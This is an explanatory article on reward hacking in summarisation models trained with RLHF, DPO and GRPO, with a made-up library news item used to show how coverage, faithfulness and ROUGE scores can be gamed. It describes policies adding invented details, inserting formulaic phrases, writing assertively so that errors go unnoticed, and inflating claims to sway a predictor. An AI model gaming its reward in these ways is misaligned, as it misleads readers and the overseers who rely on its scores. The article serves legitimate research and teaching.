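# Reward hacking in summarisation: coverage, length and faithfulness in models trained on preference signals

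## What should a summary get right, and how is a model trained to do it?

Reward hacking in summarisation occurs when a model learns to get high scores in training without writing better summaries. The score usually comes from a second model that estimates which summaries people prefer, or from an automatic measure of one quality, such as how much of the source a summary contains. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of the approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), training language models on human comparisons of summaries. Developers have since replaced many of the human judgements with judgements by large language models (LLMs), but the score is still a stand-in for quality. A model can fill its summaries with unsupported material if it is rewarded for completeness, or shorten them or strip out their content if it is rewarded only for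 accuracy.

### Three summaries of one text

Take this made-up news item:

> The public library in Harwick will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof. A storm in January damaged the roof, and rainwater ruined about 400 books, most of them from the children's section. The repairs will cost £220,000. Insurance will pay £150,000, and the town council will pay the rest from its reserves. The library, a brick building from 1911, should reopen in September. Until then a mobile library will stop at the market square every Tuesday.

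An annotator might break it into ten key facts, each a short sentence stating one important piece of information:

1. The library will close on 3 March.
2. The reason is repairs to the roof.
3. A January storm damaged the roof.
4. Rainwater ruined about 400 books.
5. Most of those books came from the children's section.
6. The repairs will cost £220,000.
7. Insurance will pay £150,000.
8. The council will pay the rest from its reserves.
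9. The library should reopen in September.
10. A mobile library will stop at the market square every Tuesday until then.

The brick and the date 1911 are true but unimportant, so they are not on the list. A thin summary of the item might be a single sentence:

> The library in Harwick will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof.

An embellished summary runs to six:

> The library in Harwick will close on 3 March to repair its roof, which a January storm damaged. Rainwater ruined about 400 books, most of them from the children's section, and several rare maps. The repairs will cost £220,000. Insurance will pay £150,000 and the council will pay the rest from its reserves. The library should reopen in September with a new café. Until then, a mobile library will stop at the market square every Tuesday. Residents have welcomed the plan.

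The maps, the café and the residents' welcome appear nowhere in the source. A balanced summary takes three sentences and leaves some things out:

> The library in Harwick will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof, which a January storm damaged. The repairs will cost £220,000, of which insurance will pay £150,000. The library should reopen in September, and until then a mobile library will stop at the market square every Tuesday.

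### Scoring faithfulness, coverage and conciseness

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary. Content that the source contradicts or does not support is hallucination, even if it is true. For example, Harwick may well be getting a café, but nobody could infer that from the news item. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary contains. Conciseness is the degree to which the summary contains only important content. Each quality that is scored separately, like these three, is called an aspect of the summary.

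To turn these definitions into percentages, Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, prompt an LLM to do two jobs. The first is fact checking. The LLM reads the source and assigns every summary sentence to one of nine categories: seven kinds of factual error (a wrong entity, a wrong circumstance, material from outside the source and so on), "other error", or "no error". The second job is matching. For every key fact, the LLM decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, lists the sentences that carry it. People can write the key facts, or an LLM can extract them. Three fractions follow:

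$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{sentences with no error}}{\text{all sentences}} \qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{key facts matched}}{\text{all key facts}} \qquad \text{conciseness}=\frac{\text{sentences matched to a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Song and colleagues call the middle one completeness. For the Harwick summaries the arithmetic gives:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
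|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 1/1 = 100% | 2/10 = 20% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Embellished | 3/6 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Balanced | 3/3 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% | 3/3 = 100% |

The thin summary has two perfect scores out of three. If it had also mentioned the brick building of 1911, only its conciseness would have dropped, to 50%. The embellished summary has perfect coverage because the sentence about September and the café still conveys the September reopening. As *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out, scores based on matching key facts do not directly assess faithfulness, so only the faithfulness score can reflect the invented detail.

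*DUALVIEW* (2026), which has an LLM predict several scores for one text, still uses the same three fractions in its prompts. LLM estimates of these fractions are noisy, however, and any training run that uses them as its target inherits that noise. When FineSurE used GPT-4 to check each sentence of news summaries for errors, its balanced accuracy against human labels was 86.4% (the average of its accuracy on sentences with and without errors). Its coverage scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 and its conciseness scores at 0.51. These correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.44 when GPT-4 also had to extract the key facts.

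When faithfulness is scored by sentence, a summary's score can also rise without any inventions being removed. If the embellished summary put the maps, the café and the residents' welcome into one closing sentence, five of its six sentences would contain no inventions, and its faithfulness would rise from 50% to 83%.

A stricter rule would close that gap by counting a summary as faithful only if every sentence is. Most faithfulness benchmarks assume this rule but collect one human label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether those labels follow it. They had five LLMs judge each sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human label with the minimum of the sentence judgements (the strict rule) and with their mean. The mean correlated better with the human label for all five LLMs on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.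 Wrongly judging one sentence unfaithful lowers the minimum more than the mean, so LLM errors could produce the same pattern. To check this, they had an annotator label 492 sentences by hand and confirmed that the LLMs' error rates were low enough for the result to hold. The most accurate LLM, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark.

In one benchmark, all five LLMs flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful; in another, they did so in 2%. Manual review of a small sample confirmed between half and nine-tenths of the flagged sentences as errors. So people often label a mostly good summary faithful even when one sentence is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on such labels may learn to overlook these errors too, but they did not train a model to test this.

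### Another meaning of "coverage"

Some papers use "coverage" in a different sense. *Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which presents a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries, defines it as the share of a summary's words that lie in fragments copied from the article. A ten-word summary with seven copied words has a coverage of 0.7. *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020) uses the same definition of coverage.

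Word overlap measures how much of the summary comes from the source, while key-fact coverage measures how much of the source reached the summary. Word overlap doesn't measure faithfulness either. The sentence "The town council ruined the library" uses only words from the Harwick item, so its word overlap is perfect, but its faithfulness and key-fact coverage are both zero. Grusky and colleagues note of their own measure that borrowed words in a new order can convey ideas absent from the article. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, use "coverage" in the key-fact sense, for how much important information from the original a summary includes.

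### From comparisons to a trained model

Training does not require any of these three scores. In the classic procedure, people judge only which of two summaries is better, and training starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate human-written summaries. The model being trained is called the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and Reddit posts, whose writers often append a summary of their own.

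The first step is to collect comparisons. For each post, the team sampled summaries from the current policy, the starting model, the poster's own text and several other sources, and hired labellers picked the better of two. A preference signal is a judgement of this kind, or a score from which one can derive it. The team released 64,832 comparisons. Its members agreed with one another on 73% of a sample of pairs and with the labellers on 77%, so even careful readers disagreed on about one pair in four.

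The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a copy of the language model with an added output layer that produces one number, $r(x,y)$, for a source $x$ and a summary $y$. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers summary $y_1$ to summary $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

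Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the winning summary and $y_l$ for the losing one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the winner scores two points above the loser, the model assigns the choice a probability of 88% and the loss for that pair is 0.13. If the winner scores two points below the loser, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

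This formula does not include the reason a summary won. Suppose a labeller picks the embellished summary over the thin one without checking the café against the news item. The loss then raises the score of every feature that distinguishes the two, including the extra facts, the extra sentences and the inventions. Length is a large part of this because preference data tend to favour longer summaries.

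In the last step the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

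where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term is the KL penalty: a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model, with $\beta$ setting the price. For a single summary the cost is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If training has made a summary 100 times more likely than it was at the start, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the cost is 0.1 × 4.6 = 0.46, so the change still pays whenever the reward model scores that summary more than 0.46 higher than the alternative. Stiennon and colleagues give the penalty two purposes. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those on which the reward model learned its scores.

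They ran this step with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which needs one more network, a value model, to estimate the reward a half-written summary will eventually receive. The reward comes only at the end, as one number for the whole text, so it doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained only by imitation.

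### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above: its best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Read backwards, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the source. That extra term cancels when two summaries of the same source are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

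$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training uses a fixed set of summary pairs, and the policy writes no new summaries during it. Any regularity that separates preferred summaries from rejected ones still influences the policy, but there is no explicit score for a developer to inspect.

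The pairs can come from automatic scores. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had 13 models summarise documents from seven domains and had an LLM grade the summaries following FineSurE. A summary could be "chosen" if it scored at least 80%, and another summary of the same document could be "rejected" if it scored at least 20 points lower. By default the score was the average of the three aspects, but they also built pairs from single aspects.

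That decision changes which pairs the rule produces from the Harwick summaries. On coverage alone, the rule chooses the embellished summary (100%) and rejects both the balanced summary (70%) and the thin one (20%). On faithfulness alone, the embellished summary loses to both, and the rule does not distinguish between the thin and balanced ones. On the average of the three scores, the balanced summary reaches 90%, the embellished 78% and the thin 73%, so no gap reaches 20 points and the rule yields no pair.

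The choice of grader also affects faithfulness. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preference pairs from a small LLM that gave each summary one overall mark from 1 to 5, and the model's measured faithfulness fell from 0.864 to 0.836. Training on pairs from a larger LLM that graded each sentence and key fact separately raised it to 0.931. Both evaluations were automatic, so they are subject to the measurement noise described above.

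Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, keeps the reward and the KL penalty and drops the value model instead. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same input, and each output's advantage, the quantity that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

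The method moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, it saves one full set of model weights in memory, and developers often draw far more samples per prompt than with PPO because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt.

If the three Harwick summaries formed such a group and the reward were coverage, the advantages would be −1.31 for the thin summary, +1.11 for the embellished one and +0.20 for the balanced one. Training would most strongly encourage the embellished summary, which contains invented content. If the reward were faithfulness, the advantages would be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, so training would encourage the thin, one-sentence summary as much as the more useful balanced one.

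Summarisation researchers now use GRPO with rewards they design themselves. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a score for matching the sources' topics with one for length. *SUMONE* (2026) is a summariser that condenses the working history of AI agents. It hides blocks of that history and has a second model reconstruct them from the summary. An LLM grades each reconstruction on precision (how much of it the original supports) and recall (how much of the original it recovers). The reward is precision plus recall, minus a length penalty. Without the penalty, the reward may favour overly long summaries that preserve most of the history.

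### What counts as reward hacking

In all of these methods training raises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when such a proxy is dangerous. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ collects. Two reward functions, with averages $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

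$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank two policies in opposite order, so that switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would rather have the two rooms clean.

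Suppose one policy always writes like the thin summary and another always writes like the embellished one, so that their average scores match those in the table. The embellishing policy scores higher on coverage, 100% to 20%, while the thin policy scores higher on faithfulness, 100% to 50%. Each score is therefore a hackable proxy for the other, and a developer who trains on one has no guarantee that the other won't fall.

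Most readers want the important facts without inventions, and would rank a balanced policy above both the thin and the embellishing ones. Ranking by coverage reverses that preference, because the embellishing policy scores 100% and the balanced one 70%. On faithfulness, the thin and balanced summaries tie at 100%, and a tie does not meet the definition. But a policy that writes several sentences about every source will sometimes include an unsupported one. If one in twenty of the balanced policy's sentences lacks support, its average falls to 95%, which ranks it below the thin policy.

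Practically every usable proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one is constant. The definition describes what could go wrong, so a proxy can be hackable even if a given training run never arrives at the bad policy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the condition too restrictive for that reason and define theirs relative to a base policy, which in summarisation would be the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one test, they trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger, more robust one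 as the true reward. Without any penalty for drifting from the base policy, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

That threshold fits a model that started with balanced summaries and drifted into thin or embellished ones. It misses a model whose score rises while its summaries stay just as useful as before, for instance because it has learned to put all its fabricated claims in one sentence. In summarisation, reward hacking is better understood to include any case where the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls.

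## What does a preference judgement pay for besides accuracy?

A reward model trained on people's choices learns whatever influenced those choices, and accuracy is only one influence. Stiennon and colleagues instructed labellers to weigh six things when comparing two summaries, in descending order of importance: whether the summary captures the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, whether it serves the post's purpose, concision and style.

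### The Reddit experiment

The team filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, roughly two-thirds of them about relationships. They kept only posts whose writers had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so that length would influence the comparisons less. Their models' summaries also had to stay under 48 tokens. Few posts can be summarised completely in that space, so a labeller sometimes has to choose between a summary that covers more of the post and one with fewer mistakes.

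One such choice appears in the paper's appendix. A woman writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, that she may cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party is hard to organise. The first summary mentions both the dress and the bridal party but claims that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The second contains no errors but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The team picked this case to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

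The team managed its labellers closely because, in an earlier project, labellers had rated a model's summaries highly while researchers thought them fairly poor. It trained the labellers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labellers also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post.

### Coverage and the overall score

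Once the models were trained, labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own) and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the models trained only by imitation on all four scales, particularly coverage. It scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries. Across models, coverage scores correlated closely with overall scores for both Reddit posts and news articles.

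The appendix's ratings of 37 individual summaries help to explain this. In 36 of them, the coverage and overall scores are within one point of each other. Thirty of the 37 received full marks for accuracy, yet their overall scores range from 1 to 7. Three of the 37 just reuse a post's title. All three got 7 for accuracy, but two of them got only 2 for overall quality because they left out most of the story.

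The accuracy score hardly varied, so it could not track the overall score closely even if labellers cared about accuracy. They did mark down the errors they noticed, since six of the seven summaries with an accuracy score below 7 received 4 or less overall. The exception was a poster's own summary, which scored 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall. Most summaries already had full marks for accuracy, so a policy's surest way to a higher overall score was to include more of the post.

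### How much of the gain was length?

Including more of the post usually takes more words, and the trained policies wrote summaries close to the upper length limit. To measure the effect of length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which policies had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. For summaries of equal length, where that logarithm is zero, the larger policy's estimated win rate against the posters' summaries was about 65%, compared with about 70% before the adjustment. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the imitation-trained model of the same size.

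That third partly reflects a preference for more information. Adding the £220,000 repair bill to the thin Harwick summary, for example, makes it both longer and better. The regression cannot separate the two, so it removes the benefit of extra facts along with any preference for length itself. Length was also not a strong guide to people's choices. Labellers chose the longer summary only 57% of the time when the larger imitation-trained model had written both summaries of a Reddit post, and 62% of the time on news articles.

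The reward model favoured length more than people did. The team had labellers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other labellers to compare each edit with the original. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model each preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). In another test, the same reward model scored a post's title written twice above the title written once in 42% of cases, though the repetition adds no information. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, so it encourages longer summaries than the labellers' own choices would justify.

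### What happens when the policy pushes the reward too far

A reward model is trained on a limited range of summaries, so its scores may become useless once the policy produces something unlike them. To find out when this happens, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

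With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted preference kept rising, while the labellers' actual preference fell behind it and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of about 18 from its starting model. The most extreme policy, at about 250, wrote long, misspelt complaints that followed a formula in which somebody "stubbornly" postpones something, this harms two areas of life, and the writer begs for help.

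According to the team, these summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts. But six of the eight printed examples also mention an attempted compromise, including those about a broken fridge, old scars and a colleague who watches films at work. None of the posters' own summaries, printed beside them, mentions one. A few of the posts may have described a compromise, but more likely the policy had learned a phrase that scored well and inserted it regardless of what the post said.

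A smaller test shows directly that a reward model can favour unsupported content. The team took posters' summaries from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to them. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, probably because requests for advice are common in the rest of the data and it had learned to associate them with good summaries. The larger reward model scored the altered version higher in only about a quarter of cases.

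Over-optimisation can also occur without a learned reward. The team also generated many summaries per post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, an older measure that counts word sequences shared with a human-written summary. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models and at a much lower level.

### Why an invention is harder to see than an omission

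Suppose a judge has a minute to compare the thin Harwick summary with the embellished one. By reading the two side by side, the judge can see that the thin summary leaves out the cost of the repairs and the reopening date, and can spot clumsy writing just as easily. The new café in the embellished summary is invented, but it looks like a real detail. To find out, the judge has to read the whole news item, since a café could be mentioned anywhere in it, and has to check every other claim the same way. A judge who skips the source may even count the café as another fact that the thin summary left out, which helps the embellished summary win.

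A simple model shows when inventing pays. Say the judge gives one point for every apparent fact, notices an invented fact with probability $q$, and deducts $c$ points for each one noticed. Adding an invention then changes the expected score by

$$(1-q)-qc,$$

which is positive whenever $q<1/(1+c)$. If the judge notices half of all inventions, a deduction of more than one point is enough to deter them. If the judge notices one in ten, it takes more than nine points.

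*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives some idea of how much people notice errors when they rate a text. The study collected 900 texts, written by four language models or by people, that summarised news, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to do the task lowered it most. Factual errors and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting information in the request, had much smaller effects. For a summary, the request contains the source article, so inconsistency is a lack of faithfulness.

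The raters earned 30 pence for each pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on a request and two responses. Hosking and colleagues cite earlier work showing that annotators look for shortcuts, which makes them more likely to judge fluency than facts.

### Confident wording hides errors

If the second group of crowdworkers had missed many errors, the regression would have underestimated how much errors matter. The researchers therefore tested the error marks in a further experiment. They had five models write 1,500 new texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure, others with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The percentages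 below exclude texts in which the model refused the task.

| Tone | Inconsistent: crowdworkers | Inconsistent: researchers | Factually wrong: crowdworkers | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although the researchers found the most errors there. The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and their whole job was to find errors. Someone who only has to pick the better of two summaries has less reason to check facts.

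Crowdworkers reported a third as many inconsistent texts as the researchers did at the default tone, and about 13% as many at the assertive tone. If we treat those ratios as the chance of noticing an invention, the deduction would have to exceed two points at the default tone and six at the assertive one. These thresholds are rough, because the researchers' percentages rest on at most about 60 texts per tone, so a difference of a few percentage points is only two or three texts. The figures also pool summaries with the other two tasks. However, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger than the differences between tones, and is harder to attribute to chance.

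Asking people to rate accuracy separately helps, but only partly. Annotators who had checked for errors first gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely. But a bad general impression also affected the error marks. When Hosking and colleagues showed annotators a text written for a different request, the annotators marked it as factually wrong more often, although it was no less accurate.

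Assertive texts also received higher overall ratings (correlation 0.68), so training on such ratings could make a model sound more confident. Llama 2, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did sound more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

In the human labels that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2026, annotators often passed a summary with one unfaithful sentence. An LLM isn't automatically a more careful judge, as Song and colleagues' results with a small LLM's overall marks showed.

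### Does agreement between annotators help?

Keeping only comparisons on which annotators agree might filter out careless judgements. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tried this with the Reddit comparisons in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They then compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries.

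| Training comparisons | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Balanced spread | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Consistency means that the summary's facts match the source, and relevance means that it selects the important content. Of the four models, the one trained on a balanced spread best predicted which summary people preferred in unseen comparisons. It also tracked relevance best, but it tracked consistency less than half as well as the model trained on high-agreement comparisons. A reward model can therefore get better at predicting preferences without getting better at detecting unfaithful summaries.

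Gooding and Mansoor attribute agreement between annotators to how much the summaries differ in quality. In one comparison, all 22 annotators rejected a garbled summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, they split 11 to 11 over two similar questions about a road trip. A reward model may learn to detect blatant faults from the first kind of comparison and to judge finer choices of content from the second.

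The numbers are too unstable to settle this, though. The random sample had almost the same mix of agreement levels as the balanced one, as the researchers note, but its correlation with consistency was 0.69 instead of 0.35, so something other than agreement must account for much of that gap. The experiment also did not test whether the annotators had overlooked errors, and annotators would agree perfectly if they all missed the same fabricated detail.

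### What else disappears from the summaries

Preference training can also remove things that judges do not look for. Style came last in the instructions to the Reddit labellers, and none of their four rating scales covered tone. In *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) measured how summarisation changes the sentiment expressed in a source. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Reddit posts and news articles in English and in machine translations into seven other languages. They scored the sentiment of sources and summaries with a classifier, then used the scores to calculate how widely sentiment varies within a text (a low value means a neutral tone) and how far the summary's distribution of sentiment diverges from the source's.

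| Training | Variation in sentiment | Divergence from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.210 | 0.082 |
| PPO | 0.121 | 0.145 |
| DPO | 0.138 | 0.132 |

PPO removed 42% of the variation and DPO removed 34%. The imitation-trained model is the right baseline because it also shortens texts, and shortening alone can flatten a text's tone.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of sentiment. When they raised its coefficient from 0.05 to 0.2, variation in sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.44. When they relaxed the penalty for emotional words only, it recovered from 0.121 to 0.167. But a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the imitation-trained baseline, which preserved sentiment best, so a stronger penalty should reduce the loss. A reward that favours neutral wording would be a simpler explanation, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

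The variation scores also seem to use different scales across experiments, since standard PPO scores between 0.44 and 0.58 in one and 0.121 in another. No people rated the summaries' tone. The study is reasonable evidence that preference training made these summaries more neutral, but weak evidence about why it did so.

A summariser can lose content in a similar way when its judge is a program that uses the summary for one purpose. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at LinkedIn to condense a member's data, including their profile, professional record, searches and job applications, into a short description. A larger LLM reads the description and a job advertisement and predicts whether the member will apply. The reward depends on how well that prediction matches what the member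 did, and it includes no check of the description against its sources.

The researchers tried two versions of this reward. The first is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The second depends on confidence: if the member did apply, it is

$$R=\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no}),$$

and if not, the sign is reversed. When the predictor's probabilities for "yes" and "no" are 90% and 10%, this reward is 2.2, and at 99% and 1% it is 4.6. The first version would pay 1 in both cases. The second keeps paying for anything that makes a correct prediction more certain, up to a cap of 6.

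With the confidence reward, the descriptions focused on members' recent activity and used little from the other sources. One example, about an invented member, repeats several times that the person applies for cloud engineering and database administration jobs, then adds that their relevance score for such jobs is "extremely high". That claim does little to describe the member, but it could well influence the predictor.

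An LLM judge's scores support only part of this account. Accuracy was lower than with the reward for correct predictions (84.7% against 89.5%), and conciseness was much lower (75% against 94%). But coverage, here the share of sources reflected in the description, hardly changed (80.1% against 80.7%). A source may count as covered even if it is mentioned only briefly, so the score could miss a loss of detail. The claim that the model neglected most of its sources therefore rests on the researchers' reading of the descriptions.

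Without a length limit, the descriptions also grew so quickly that Arora and colleagues stopped training early. They later added a penalty for descriptions over 150 tokens. Some descriptions also ended with a ranked list of jobs the member might like, and the sources did not always support these lists.

The rewards also gave the model no reason to leave out invented details. Given only a member's current role and education, the model wrote that the person's skills included leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues present this as a useful way to fill gaps in sparse profiles, and it may well improve the predictions, but in a summary of the source these details are hallucinations.

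## How can a summary score well on coverage and still be wrong?

People who compare whole summaries tend to prefer fuller ones. A developer can also encourage fuller summaries without these comparisons, by training on a coverage score. This score needs an automatic test of whether a piece of the source appears in the summary. Common tests check for shared words, matching facts, matching topics or questions the summary can answer, or use an LLM's judgement. A summary can pass any of these tests and still misreport its source.

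### Shared words

ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, and the summary and the reference have $m$ and $n$, the score in its usual form is

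$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose the reference for the Harwick item is the thin summary, "The library in Harwick will close on 3 March for repairs to its roof." Two other summaries then score as follows:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The library in Harwick will close on 3 May for repairs to its roof. | 93% | 93% |
| Roof repairs will shut the Harwick library from 3 March. | 67% | 33% |

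The first summary gets the date wrong by two months, but that error affects only one word in fourteen. The second is accurate but loses most of its ROUGE-L score because it puts the same facts in a different order.

### Questions and blanks

Question-based scorers test whether a reader could learn the source's facts from the summary. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues take sentences from the article, hide one named entity in each and have a question-answering model look for the missing entity in the summary. The score is either the overlap between the model's answers and the hidden entities or the probability the model assigns to the correct answers.

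This method might produce the question "Insurance will pay ____" from the Harwick item. A summary that says "Insurance will pay £150,000 for the ruined books" supplies the right answer, although the money is for the roof. The invented café doesn't affect the score, because the questions come from the source, which doesn't mention a café.

The method still predicted human ratings better than ROUGE did, though both correlated only weakly with them. On three systems' summaries of 100 news articles, the probability version had a correlation of 0.31 with readers' ratings of relevance (how well a summary captures the important parts of the article), compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

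*The Summary Loop* (2021) blanks out words in the source and measures how many of them a model can restore with the summary's help. A bare list of keywords would do well on this test, so the reward also includes a fluency score, and a length limit keeps the summary short. The paper names brevity, fluency and coverage as the three pillars of a good summary, but not faithfulness. The reward therefore doesn't directly penalise a fluent sentence that the source doesn't support, though the sentence takes up space that could be used to cover more of the source.

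### Key facts

Key-fact matching, which FineSurE uses, is harder to fool because it tests whole statements, but it depends on the matcher. A lenient one might accept "The repairs will cost £250,000" as a match for "The repairs will cost £220,000" because the sentences differ by only one digit. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) guards against this by instructing its LLM judge to require an exact match for any number or date.

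That rule doesn't catch every distortion. "The council will pay £150,000 and insurance will pay the rest" contains the right amount and both payers, but swaps their shares. A careful matcher would reject it, but would still miss invented details such as the café.

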